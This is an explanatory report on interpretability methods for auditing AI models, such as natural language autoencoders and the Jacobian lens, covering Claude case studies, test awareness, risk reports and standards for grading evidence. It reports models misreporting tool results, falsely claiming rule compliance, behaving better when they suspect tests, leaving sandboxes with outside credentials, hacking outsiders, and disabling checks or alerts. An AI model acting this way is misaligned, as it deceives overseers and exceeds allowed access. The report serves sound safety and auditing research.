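Plain copies of the model produce nonsense at first, because they have never received an activation as input. The researchers start by training both on summaries of text, which Claude Opus 4.5 wrote when asked to imagine what a language model would be "thinking about" at that point in the text. This initial training gives an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4, and the main training raises it to 0.6 to 0.8. The researchers concede that the summaries introduce unknown biases, since Claude's guesses about how a model thinks influence what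 the verbaliser learns to write.

Training doesn't reward explanations for being true, or even readable. In some early runs without the summaries, the explanations turned into garbled text while the FVE went up. To check whether the final NLAs used a hidden code, the researchers paraphrased the explanations, reordered their points and translated them into French. The FVE fell only slightly, so the reconstructor mostly relies on the ordinary meaning of the words.

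### False explanations

A substantial share of the claims in NLA explanations are false, and more training doesn't reduce that share. For example, an explanation generated for a passage about Korean historical records included a specific source that the passage didn't mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about general themes were more reliable than claims about names or quotations, and that claims recurring at several tokens were more likely to be true. When they deleted claims one at a time, removing a true claim damaged the reconstruction more, on average, than removing a false one, but the effect was too noisy to show whether any single claim was true.

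All these checks compare claims about the text with the text itself, which anyone can do. A claim that the model suspects it is being tested can't be checked this way. The verbaliser is a capable language model, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues warn that it could infer things that the activation doesn't contain. Nor can they tell which part of an activation led to a given phrase. Some information may also be impossible to put into words. For example, a model with a backdoor might be unable to describe the trigger even though other methods can detect it.

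Compute also limits coverage. At about 500 tokens per explanation, an NLA would generate 5 million tokens to explain every token in a 10,000-token transcript. The researchers consider full coverage impractical at roughly this scale, so auditors have to choose which parts of a transcript to explain.

### The Jacobian lens

Another Anthropic tool, the Jacobian lens, also reads out the concepts a model represents at its intermediate layers, but it can't produce a made-up explanation of them. A Jacobian is a table showing how much each output of a calculation would change if each input changed slightly. The researchers average these tables over many token positions to get one linear map per layer. Each map converts an activation into a list of related words.

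Noise can distort the average. If nine positions give 1 and a tenth gives 11, the average is 2, twice the typical value. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe a version, the J++ lens, that sorts activations into clusters, calculates a map for each, and mostly discards the clusters that give poor results. In their tests, it was better at finding the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning. They ask readers to treat the work as preliminary.

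Because the map is linear, the lens may miss information that a model stores non-linearly and that an NLA might in principle recover. An auditor could use the lens to check whether a concept in an NLA explanation also appears in a simpler reading of the same activation. If it does, the concept is less likely to have been made up by the NLA, but its absence wouldn't prove the explanation false.

### Tracing faults in Claude Opus 4.6

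Anthropic wanted to know why early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. In one transcript, the NLA explanations described the user as a Russian speaker before the prompt mentioned vodka. The model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". Across five transcripts, each with a different language, the explanations mentioned the language of the eventual answer long before the model used it, and rarely mentioned other foreign languages.

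The researchers guessed that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with an answer left in the original language. They searched the training data and found such examples. The search is a good independent check because it doesn't rely on the NLA, but only retraining without those examples could confirm that they caused the fault.

A second case is closer to an auditor's concerns. Researchers had Opus 4.6 solve a sum using a tool they had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct 491. The model reported 491 and didn't mention that the tool had returned a different number. The NLA explanations suggested that the model had worked out the answer before calling the tool. They referred to deception only at the token where the model gave its answer, so the researchers concluded that the model had noticed the discrepancy but hadn't planned to deceive.

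An attribution graph supported the first part of this account. It showed that features for "ends with 91" were active while the model was still reading the problem, and that this early answer had more influence than the tool's result. The graph shows where 491 came from but not whether the model meant to mislead anyone, so the conclusion about intent, which matters more for safety, depends on the NLA.

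In both investigations, the researchers had seen the strange behaviour in the model's output before they used the tools, which helped to explain it.

### Changing an explanation to change the answer

The researchers also tested whether the content of an explanation affects what the model does. They asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, but included a formula in its instructions that rewarded even ones. The model usually gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers then changed "reward" to "penalty" in the NLA explanation produced at the end of the formula, and passed both versions through the reconstructor. When they added the difference between the two resulting vectors to the model's activations, the model gave odd numbers much more often. Adding a random vector had less effect.

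The edit contained no instruction to choose an odd number, so the result is fair evidence that the model was using its information about the reward. However, small changes to the prompt alter the behaviour, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say the experiment doesn't seem to replicate on Anthropic's public interface.

The experiment with odd numbers is relevant to a finding from the audit of Claude Mythos Preview. The model had to complete a task without using macros. It used one anyway and added a line to its script stating that it hadn't. NLA explanations described an attempt to mislead whoever would grade the work, but the model's written reasoning didn't mention one. Anyone who reads the script can see the false line, so only the claim about motive depends on the NLA. The experiment shows that an NLA can detect reasoning about rewards in another model, but it doesn't show that the NLA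 described the motive correctly here.

### Suspecting a test without mentioning it

If a model classifies a situation as a test, it may behave better than usual. In one of Anthropic's tests, Opus 4.6 receives information that an engineer is going to retire it and is having an affair. In the published transcript, it doesn't blackmail him and its reasoning never mentions a test, but an NLA explanation includes the phrase "constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

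To measure this more widely, the researchers picked 50 random tokens from each of the model's responses and generated an explanation for each token. Another model judged whether each explanation referred to a test, and the researchers counted a transcript if at least one of its explanations did. Two researchers graded 186 explanations by hand and agreed with the judge on 97% of them.

This measure indicated suspicion of a test in more than 5% of Opus 4.6's transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations. On seven of those ten, the transcripts contained no written suspicion. Noqta, a technology website, reports rates of roughly 16% on a test of destructive coding and 26% on a coding benchmark, but under 1% in real conversations on Claude.ai. The measure also flagged 2 of 50 internal coding sessions, and both were conversations about designing evaluations.

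These percentages depend on how many tokens the researchers sample. If the judge wrongly flagged 1 explanation in 1,000, it would flag about 5% of innocent transcripts at 50 explanations per transcript, and about 18% at 200. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues accept that their rule is arbitrary and recommend using the measure only to compare evaluations with each other.

The researchers checked the measure in three ways. It was higher on evaluations than in ordinary use, it usually fell when they rewrote prompts to be more realistic, and it rose or fell when they pushed the model's activations towards or away from the idea of a test. The first two results could mean that the model suspects a test, or that the verbaliser is itself detecting an artificial scenario. The third is stronger evidence because the prompt stays the same, but the researchers had added the idea of a test to the same activations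 that the verbaliser reads.

In the blackmail test, Opus 4.6 wrote down its suspicion more often than the NLA detected it, partly because 50 tokens are a small sample of a long response. But the explanations didn't mention the suspicion even next to the words in which the model expressed it. The researchers could see this failure only because the model had written down its suspicion.

### An audit with and without training data

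Marks and colleagues' auditing game left it unclear how much interpretability helped the successful teams and how much the training data did. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave the same misaligned model to an AI agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and varied the agent's tools. To win, the agent had to discover that the model was knowingly exploiting biases in the systems that score its answers.

According to Noqta, agents with NLAs succeeded in 12 to 15% of runs, compared with under 3% for the baselines. The agents with NLAs could succeed without any training data, which earlier tools hadn't reliably achieved. In a typical success, the agent asked for a recipe, noticed that the model had added chocolate, and found explanations that linked this to known biases. SAEs didn't reliably help. They revealed a feature for chocolate in recipes, but not the idea that connected the model's odd habits.

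When agents could search only the first stage of the training data, which contained the documents describing the biases, text search worked well and the NLA added nothing. Agents did worse with all the training data because they mostly searched the later stages. An auditor with good data and a good idea of where to look may therefore not need an NLA.

The test was not fully blind. The researchers trained the NLA at a layer where Lindsey and colleagues, who knew the objective, had already found a relevant feature. Explanations from NLAs at a later layer mentioned individual biases but not the general idea. The verbaliser also started as a copy of the misaligned model, which had learned about the biases in training. An auditor would use the same setup with a real model, but it means that the explanations may have come from the training documents rather than the activation. Either kind of explanation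 could lead an auditor to the fault, but only one derived from the activation would show what the model was representing at that moment.

An NLA with a 15% success rate can help find a fault, but a failed run is only weak evidence that there is none. If the chance of such a fault was 10% beforehand, one unsuccessful run lowers it only to about 8.6%. Ten independent runs, each with a 13% chance of success, would find the fault about 75% of the time, but someone would still have to recognise the correct report among the wrong ones.

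### Weight in system cards and risk reports

A system card is a developer's description of a new model and its test results. *Section 4a*, an outside summary of the card for Mythos Preview, reports that interpretability tools regularly found representations of rule violation, concealment and manipulation while the model was doing something it shouldn't. The tools found these even when the model's written reasoning showed no sign of them. Anthropic found no coherent misaligned goals but concluded that a risk remained. The interpretability findings seem to have added to its concern about particular actions without determining its overall conclusion.

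Anthropic makes a similar claim in the card for Claude Mythos 5. It says the model sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals, and that interpretability analyses indicate the model "is aware that these actions are transgressive". "Aware" is a strong word for this evidence, since a representation of rule-breaking could be active simply because the model recognises what kind of action it is taking. When it announced the model, Anthropic based its headline conclusion, that the level of misaligned behaviour was low, on an automated assessment of what the model did.

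Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, makes the role of such evidence easier to see, because it divides its argument into numbered claims. Claim 3 is that an unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment is very unlikely. Four others support it:

- Anthropic's experience with earlier models makes it unlikely (3.1).
- Its experience with deliberately adversarial training makes it somewhat unlikely (3.2).
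- The specific training of these models was somewhat unlikely to produce it (3.3).
- The alignment assessment makes it unlikely (3.4).

Internal evidence can contribute to the fourth of these, alongside behavioural tests. Anthropic also notes the limitation that models may suspect more often than the company believes that they are being tested. According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low".

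When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 in November, it stated how the new model changed this argument. According to thezvi's *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, greater capabilities weakened Claim 3.4, but Anthropic considered its conclusions overdetermined, meaning that the remaining evidence was enough to support them. If so, the conclusions did not depend on the internal evidence behind Claim 3.4.

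Internal evidence could matter more as models more often express suspicion that they are being tested. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files outside a deliberately weakened sandbox in 3.1% of more than 1,800 scenarios, down from 39% for Mythos 5. But Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 also expressed suspicion of testing more often than any other recent Claude model.

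The low 3.1% figure could reflect better behaviour or better recognition of tests. Suppose the model never leaves the sandbox when it suspects a test. If it suspects a test in none of the scenarios, its rate of leaving in unsuspected scenarios is 3.1%, but if it suspects one in 90% of them, that rate is 31%. To choose between these explanations, auditors need to know how often the model suspects a test, and the NLA measure is not calibrated to estimate that.

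### Explaining the cybersecurity incidents

Anthropic faced a similar question after incidents in which Claude hacked outsiders. It told Congress that the incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration" of the tests, not as evidence of misaligned goals. The AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin criticised the letter, which Anthropic later walked back. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by thezvi, records that Dario Amodei agreed it could have been handled better.

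Misconfiguration can explain how a model reached a real network, but not why it continued, which depends on how it represented the situation. The incident would look more like a mistake if the model's activations represented the targets as part of an exercise, and much worse if they represented the targets as real victims. Evidence that the model represented its actions as breaking a rule wouldn't distinguish these cases, because a hacking exercise also involves breaking into systems.

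When Anthropic released Mythos 5, it already had the interpretability finding about transgressive actions, which roughly pointed to the misalignment that came to light after one of these incidents. Anthropic's audit still underestimated that misalignment.

### What outside reviewers can check

METR has reviewed several of Anthropic's arguments, with different access each time. For the *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic gave METR an unredacted version of its Opus 4.6 report, along with other materials. METR found that the report generally represented its evidence clearly, though further analysis would have improved some parts.

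METR published its comments on the August report in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers describe their work as relatively lightweight and based solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but didn't, and the reviewers didn't change any conclusions during that process. In thezvi's summary, METR questioned the method but affirmed that the risk was low. Reviewers who work only from a report can judge whether its conclusions follow from the evidence it describes, but they can't find out whether an NLA explanation was false or whether someone left out transcripts that didn't fit.

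Giving auditors more access doesn't necessarily let the public check more. In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) used internal data and staff interviews to estimate how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing the details would help other developers go faster. The assessment did not cover model internals, but the same argument could apply to them.

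METR also reviewed several developers at once for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Any company could withdraw partway through for any reason and could redact non-public information about itself. METR explicitly noted redactions only where it judged them highly relevant to its conclusions about risk.

Anthropic has since given METR researchers employee-level access, which could let them rerun an analysis instead of reading about it. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs welcomed the step but said "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". A team that size would have to choose which findings to check, and NLAs alone can produce far more text than six people can read.

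Reviewers also need the right version of the model. METR tested an early version of Mythos 5.2 that was stronger at AI research than the one Anthropic released. Measurements of one version's internals would need at least a spot check on the other version.

### Replication on open models

Other researchers can test the method but not the findings about Claude. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues (2026) released their training code and NLAs for several open models, and anyone can try these NLAs on the website Neuronpedia. Training an NLA for a model with 27 billion parameters took them a day and a half on 16 high-end chips.

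*Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) tested NLAs on four models from three families. An NLA built for one model also worked on lightly retrained versions of it, and reconstruction quality fell noticeably only for the largest model. Reusing NLAs in this way would make frequent updates less work to audit, but the drop for the largest model is discouraging for audits of frontier systems.

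Successful reconstruction doesn't show that the explanations are good descriptions. A list of odd details might identify an activation without describing it well, just as a shelf mark identifies a book without revealing its plot. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites an example from Chalnev, who independently developed a very similar method. Chalnev's explanations identified the right activation among 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, but simple linear probes were better at classifying the same activations. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) makes the same objection in its title.

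*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* also argues that a monitor with access to activations has an advantage over someone reading the transcript only when the activations support a conclusion that the input doesn't, such as one about a secret learned in fine-tuning. This standard is hard for the blackmail test to meet, because a careful reader might also find the story about Kyle contrived. The hidden objective in the auditing task meets it more easily, because a request for a recipe doesn't show why the model adds chocolate.

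*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) uses a test designed to isolate such hidden knowledge. Researchers trained NLAs on Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, and gave the model English essays by native speakers of nine different languages. They tested whether the NLA could reveal the writer's native language, and also asked the model directly, in 32 phrasings, to check that it couldn't or wouldn't say. This kind of test fills an important gap in the evaluations by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, who acknowledge that a language model given the full text would probably do well on them.

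### The faults missing from published cases

Developers choose which internal findings to publish, and readers usually don't learn how many investigations failed. Ten good case studies could come from 12 attempts or from 200. Outside reviewers could correct for this selection if they had a record of every transcript researchers examined and every explanation they rejected.

Even a complete record would leave out faults that nobody noticed. People noticed the language switching and the misreported sum in the model's behaviour, so these cases give little evidence of how often interpretability would find a fault that had not yet appeared there.

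## Expert arguments for and against relying on partial explanations

Interpretability researchers know they can learn little from published successes about how often their methods fail, and they disagree about what to do next. Some want to keep working towards a complete account of how models compute. Others expect explanations to stay partial and want to use them alongside other methods. A few critics think the field studies models at the wrong level. Auditors need to know whether several imperfect methods can together support a claim that a model lacks a fault.

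### Full understanding as the goal

In his essay *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025), Dario Amodei argued that researchers could learn to diagnose models from the inside and should hurry because models were improving quickly. Leo Gao, who led OpenAI's work on sparse circuits, argued for ambitious interpretability in December 2025.

Fully understanding a model would let auditors directly check claims that it lacks something, such as a hidden objective. Developers can already see every weight and activation in a model. If researchers could translate all of them into terms people understand, the explanation would include any hidden objective, even one that had never affected the model's behaviour. Behavioural tests can't provide this assurance, because they cover only the inputs someone has tried.

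But the argument assumes that such a description exists and that researchers can find it in time with the resources they have. Studies of small models support the first assumption for some behaviours, though Gao and colleagues themselves suspect that capable models do some complex tasks in ways that have no simple description.

The second assumption has less support. Google DeepMind's interpretability team once pursued full reverse-engineering, but in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) it explains why that still seems far out of reach. Models spread features across several layers. SAEs leave an approximation error that doesn't seem to be going away, and models compensate for damage, which makes causal tests harder to interpret. Long conversations and tool calls add complexity. The team saw some progress on models trained to be interpretable, but no sign that the techniques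 would become cheap enough for frontier models. It doesn't rule out that full reverse-engineering could succeed with more time and investment.

Amodei wanted interpretability to reliably detect most model problems by 2027, a more modest target than full understanding. If "most" means 80%, a clean result would lower a 10% chance of a fault to about 2.2%. That would be very useful, but auditors would have to measure the detection rate, as they would for any other test.

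### Google DeepMind's change of direction

Neel Nanda, who led the study of modular addition and now heads the DeepMind team, used to hold the ambitious view. According to Robert Wiblin, who interviewed him, Nanda now thinks the most ambitious vision is probably dead. *Interview Neel Nanda on the race to read AI minds* quotes him: "I just don't see a realistic world" in which researchers understand enough for robust guarantees. In May 2025 he had already argued that interpretability would not reliably find deception but was worth having as one of several layers of protection.

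Nanda's team reorganised its work around this view. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* describes the team's shift towards proxy tasks, which are problems on today's models that give measurable feedback and stand in for a harder future problem. One such task is finding a hidden goal that other researchers have planted in a model. The team starts with the simplest methods, such as prompting or a probe, and tries complicated ones only when those fail.

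The team blames part of its slow progress on the lack of such tasks. It spent much of 2024 improving SAEs, mainly by lowering their approximation error for a given number of active features. But nobody knew what a lower error meant in practice if it was still above zero. The team learned more when it used SAEs for a specific task and compared them with simpler methods, which often performed better.

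Its main example of the new approach comes from Anthropic. In alignment tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behaviour had unexpectedly dropped to 0%, because the model recognised the tests and chose the most ethical action. Jack Lindsey's team used a technique called steering to subtract a vector associated with test recognition from the model's activations, and the rate rose to about 8%. The vector came from a single pair of contrasting prompts and worked better than anything the researchers got from SAEs. The team had only a very incomplete understanding of what was happening inside the model.

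This is good evidence that auditors can use a model's internals without fully explaining them. The 8% figure is harder to interpret. As the DeepMind team acknowledges, it is hard to verify that removing the model's awareness of a test caused a change in behaviour, since the intervention may have side effects. Steering also only partly suppressed that awareness, so the true rate could be higher or lower.

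Critics of the pragmatic approach worry that researchers will optimise for the measurement rather than the goal. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* argues that if interpretability work has to beat black-box methods, it will survive only where it scores well, whether or not it produces understanding. The DeepMind team recognises a similar danger. A lie detector that catches only explicit statements such as "I should lie now" could score perfectly on a benchmark but miss real strategic deception.

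Others object to choosing research by its expected payoff. One commenter under *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* pointed out that Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted the uses of their theories before developing them. Another replied that the vast majority of progress comes from modest steps. This is a reasonable dispute about how to fund research, but an auditor who has to reach a conclusion about this year's model can't wait for it to be settled. The auditor needs measurements of how well methods perform on relevant faults, and proxy tasks are the only part of the field designed to supply them.

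### The level of analysis

Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott raised a more fundamental objection in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (May 2025). They argue that reverse-engineering is the wrong way to study a complex system, whose behaviour emerges from very many interacting parts. For example, meteorologists forecast storms from pressure and temperature without tracking individual molecules. If AI models are similar, a correct account of every attention head might still not reveal whether a model tends to deceive people. A commenter who appears to be Hendrycks later called the disappointing results of the mechanistic approach "entirely foreseeable".

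The success with Sonnet 4.5 partly supports this objection. The researchers changed a broad tendency by altering one direction in the activations, without needing to know which components had produced it. Still, some component-level findings do predict behaviour, as when Lindsey and colleagues swapped Claude 3.5 Haiku's "Texas" features for "California" ones. But that experiment explained one answer to one prompt, and a tendency to deceive would involve many situations.

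The comparison with weather is also weak for audits. Meteorologists can ignore single molecules because one molecule almost never changes the forecast, but one trigger phrase in a prompt can activate a backdoor in a language model. A description based on the model's general tendencies could easily miss that backdoor, so an auditor can't choose one level of analysis in advance. A broad measure suits a fault that affects most of what a model does, while finding a narrow backdoor may require searching the model's features or training examples.

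### Anthropic's new priorities

In May 2026, Seth and Sankarapu described a retreat from ambitious interpretability at the largest laboratories, with Anthropic as the exception. Anthropic announced its own change on December 3, 2026. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that the interpretability team's main focus had been to understand models fully by breaking them into interpretable components, but that over the previous year it had moved towards work that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and towards studying models at different levels of abstraction.

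One argument for relying on partial explanations is that reading a model's outputs and written reasoning may become less effective for catching problems. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning. OpenAI reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Lindsey concludes that methods that inspect activations are becoming more urgent.

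He also points to the growing number of real incidents, including cyberattacks on people and systems and attempts to cover up forbidden actions. Investigators want to know what the model was "thinking" when it acted, or what in the situation led to its decision. The team now concentrates on monitoring misalignment that models don't put into words and on tracing the causes of unwanted behaviour, along with basic research on how models think and generalise.

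Incident investigations, like the published case studies of Opus 4.6, start from a known fault, so they reveal little about faults that haven't been discovered. Monitoring is closer to what an auditor needs, but even when a monitor works well enough for the developer, an auditor needs to know how often it misses problems before treating the absence of an alert as evidence that nothing is wrong.

### Claims that behaviour alone cannot support

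Seth and Sankarapu, who both work for the company Lexsi Labs, start with the claims that regulators want developers to make. They argue that behavioural tests can't support some of these claims, such as that a model has no hidden objective, and that developers need mechanistic evidence for them.

Some experts call a safety claim "fragile" if an independent party can't reproduce the check, or if the evidence is the wrong kind to support the claim. A fragile claim may still be true. By this definition, a developer's claim that its model has no hidden objective would be fragile if it rested on a few well-understood circuits, or on internal analyses that outsiders couldn't repeat.

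Seth and Sankarapu cite a study of reasoning models that found a "refusal cliff" to show what outputs can hide. Probes indicated a tendency to refuse a request during much of a model's reasoning, but this tendency dropped sharply just before the model began its answer. Someone who read only the answer couldn't have known this. The study shows that activations can contain safety-relevant information that the output lacks, but the researchers already knew which property they were looking for.

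Even if behavioural tests are insufficient, it doesn't follow that mechanistic evidence is needed, because auditors can also supplement those tests by examining how a model was trained. In the auditing games, a search of the training data could reveal a planted objective without any analysis of activations. A developer might likewise argue that nothing in training rewarded a certain kind of misbehaviour. Such evidence also has gaps, since nobody fully understands how training shapes a model's goals.

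Barez and colleagues ask whether understanding how models work actually makes them safer. They say it isn't clear that current mechanistic approaches are suitable and sufficient for the crucial failures that other methods handle badly. They treat the field as one methodology among many and list the question of when mechanistic understanding is necessary at all as an open problem. The link from understanding a model to making it safer is therefore largely untested. Barez and colleagues also warn that partial or incorrect understanding can create false confidence, which would make an audit worse than one whose auditors admitted its limits.

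### Several imperfect methods together

Nanda's position depends on the idea that several imperfect protections together can catch many more faults than one alone. If three methods each detect 70% of faults, independently of one another, all three miss a fault only 2.7% of the time (0.3³).

Now suppose that 20% of faults escape every method, perhaps because the model behaves well whenever it recognises a test. Each method can still detect 70% of all faults if it finds 87.5% of the others. But the chance that all three miss a fault is now

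0.2 + 0.8 × 0.125³ ≈ 20.2%

The table shows the effect of adding more methods of this kind, assuming a 10% chance of a fault beforehand and no false alarms.

| Number of methods | Faults missed, independent errors | Chance of a fault after a clean audit | Faults missed, shared blind spot | Chance of a fault after a clean audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 3.2% | 30% | 3.2% |
| 2 | 9% | 1.0% | 21.3% | 2.3% |
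| 3 | 2.7% | 0.3% | 20.2% | 2.2% |
| 5 | 0.2% | 0.03% | 20.0% | 2.2% |

If the methods share a blind spot, the fourth and fifth add almost nothing. An auditor who measured each method separately would find a detection rate of 70% with or without the shared blind spot, and would see no sign that the combined results differ so much.

A weak method can improve an audit more than a strong one if it fails for different reasons. Suppose an auditor already uses three methods with the shared blind spot and adds an internal method that detects only 30% of faults, both inside and outside that blind spot. The share of missed faults falls from 20.2% to 14.1%. Adding another behavioural test with a 70% detection rate and the same blind spot would lower it only to 20.0%. This is the best argument for including interpretability in an audit, even though it often does worse than other methods when researchers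 test it alone.

### Where the blind spots overlap

OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes how the company uses fixed tests, observations from training and real use, and AI agents that search for ways to make a model misbehave. It argues that the three together provide stronger evidence than any one alone, but none of them requires a mechanistic explanation.

Searching agents and monitoring of real work find different problems. The searching agents have found models using other people's credentials, removing checks that blocked their progress and fabricating replacement records, and OpenAI turns such discoveries into new fixed tests. Monitoring revealed an agent that had disabled security alerts because a user told it not to send Slack messages.

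But OpenAI acknowledges that some of its methods share a weakness with fixed tests. To compare models on realistic tasks, it replays real conversations and has another model simulate the responses of tools, and inconsistencies in those responses can reveal that the setting is artificial. Models don't always behave better when they suspect a test. In one OpenAI study, models that did a lot of "metagaming" (roughly, reasoning about the test itself) respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. Models that scored better on the test still tended to do better in real use, so the test remained useful for comparing them.

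Internal methods could fill this gap, as steering did for Sonnet 4.5, but their errors may not be independent of those made by people reading the text. A deception probe trained on examples that people recognised as deceptive from the text may miss the same subtle cases that readers miss. An NLA may describe a scenario as artificial because the text looks artificial, so its explanation can add less evidence than it seems to.

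A layered case can also depend on a single assumption without anyone intending it. In November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside evaluators, including Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI models. As reported by thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo will assess four claims:

- Training did not give the models an incentive to subvert oversight.
- Strong tests and red-teaming do not bring out subversion.
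- The models have not attempted it during internal use.
- The reasoning behind such an attempt would be detectable.

If the last claim is false, the second and third both become weaker, because a model could subvert oversight during a test or real work without anyone recognising it. The claim about training incentives would be weakened less, since the evidence for it comes largely from training data and records. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) warns that the limits of many monitoring techniques are poorly understood and that some of the most useful ones could degrade as AI develops. That would weaken the last claim, which supports the others. Goodfire, another of the evaluators, will analyse model internals, mainly to monitor and debug training runs, and its findings might provide a partly separate check.

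### Measuring joint misses

To find out how much several methods achieve together, researchers have to run all of them on the same faulty models and count the faults that every method misses. AuditBench comes close, since its agent tried 13 set-ups on the same 56 models. One black-box tool exposed a planted habit that none of the white-box tools had helped to find, which is an encouraging sign that different methods miss different faults.

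The tests still cover too few different faults. If at least one method found each of the 14 behaviours in AuditBench, the true share of faults that every method misses (joint misses) could be as high as 19%, at 95% confidence, even if the behaviours were a random sample of possible faults. That is almost as large as the blind spot in the table. To show a joint miss rate below 2.7%, researchers would need to test about 110 different faults and find no joint misses. They would also have to include faults that the model conceals well, since those are the most likely to escape several methods at once.

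Combining methods also produces more false alarms. If three methods each flag 5% of sound models, and their errors are independent, the three together will flag about 14%. Auditors then need a rule to decide which alarms to dismiss. Every real fault they dismiss lowers the combined detection rate, so researchers should measure that rate for the whole procedure, including the people who make the final decision.

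## Proposed standards for grading interpretability evidence

Before auditors combine pieces of evidence, someone has to decide whether each piece is good enough to use. The AI Assurance Levels proposed by Brundage and colleagues specify how much access and time an audit needs, but not how to judge an explanation of a model's internals. In 2026, several groups suggested ways to do that, ranging from asking researchers to state their assumptions to setting numerical thresholds that an outside verifier would check. Most of these proposals have been tested little or not at all in practice.

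### Two peer-reviewed papers that disagreed

An auditor can't rely on peer review alone to decide which explanation to believe. In a position paper at the ACL conference in July 2026, Lan and colleagues describe two peer-reviewed studies, one of them *A Toy Model of Universality*, of how small networks learn to combine permutations and perform similar operations. The studies reached contradictory conclusions about the mechanism. A third study later found that each was partly right and that differences in method had made their results incomparable. An auditor who had read only one of the first two would have had little reason to doubt it.

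Lan and colleagues propose a shared website where researchers would keep posting replications, failures and criticisms after a paper appears. Much of this material already exists in scattered places. For example, someone re-tested the "Mary" and "John" circuit with causal scrubbing and reported in a forum comment that it recovered only a fraction of the original logit difference. The site, which is still only a proposal, would also record which assumptions each claim depends on. People following a claim would get a warning if one of its assumptions turned out to be false, which would help auditors whose conclusions rest on old findings.

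### Stating the assumptions behind a causal claim

If a researcher patches an attention head and the model's answer changes, the patch clearly had an effect. But to conclude that the head normally produces the answer, the researcher must also assume, among other things, that the patch didn't activate a usually dormant route. Lin and Liu call such conditions identification assumptions, a term from economics, where researchers routinely state them. They argue that a good faithfulness score cannot replace these assumptions.

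They propose that any interpretability paper making a causal claim should:

1. say in the abstract that the claim is causal and not just an association;
2. name the strategy that is supposed to identify the cause;
3. list the assumptions in a numbered section, with reasons and evidence for each;
4. for each core assumption, test it, show how the result changes without it, or say what finding would count against it;
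5. discuss how the conclusions would change if key assumptions failed.

One coder reviewed ten well-known papers to show the need for this rule. None had a section on identification assumptions, though six discussed some of them. Five papers used a score such as faithfulness to support a causal claim without stating the assumptions separately, and three partly did so. The two that did not do this were both about how interpretability methods fail.

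Two coders then reviewed 30 papers and again found no dedicated section. They disagreed more about which papers used a score in place of assumptions. The count is 19 if every disagreement is resolved with the more lenient label and 26 if it is resolved with the harsher one. They gave the same label to 77% of the papers, but Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.43 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). Lin and Liu don't treat the count as a precise estimate.

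The larger review has a more serious weakness, because its coders worked from titles, abstracts and publication details and would have missed any assumptions that appeared only in the main text. The first review searched the main texts, but some of its labels are debatable. It records no test of assumptions in the paper by Wang and colleagues, although they deliberately searched for gaps in their circuit and found large ones. That search bears directly on one of the assumptions that Lin and Liu say the paper should have listed, that the circuit includes every route to the answer.

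The rule could be useful even if the counts are wrong. Work with SAEs often assumes that the dictionary recovers the model's own features. Lin and Liu cite a later study by Leask and colleagues, which found that about a third of the features in a larger SAE were missing from a smaller one trained on the same data. If the earlier papers had stated the assumption, auditors would have known which conclusions to reconsider. But the rule sets no minimum standard, so a paper could assume that its circuit is complete, give a weak reason and still comply. Lin and Liu accept that sections on assumptions could become boilerplate.

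### Checklists and letter grades

Lan and colleagues offer a checklist for claims that a small circuit performs a task. A language model reads the written explanation and marks ten items:

- It claims to have found a small circuit.
- The circuit is sufficient for the task.
- The circuit is necessary for the task.
- The circuit really is small.
- The result holds on new data.
- The examples aren't hand-picked.
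- Interventions support the causal claim.
- The researchers compared the result with a null baseline.
- The result is stable across random seeds.
- The researchers tried the alternatives when two components tied for removal.

They tested this tool on a toy explanation of the "Mary" and "John" circuit, which passed every item except the last two.

The tool checks only whether the text provides evidence for each item, so it can't detect incorrect evidence. Shi and colleagues had to run new experiments to find the unnecessary connections in the real "Mary" and "John" circuit.

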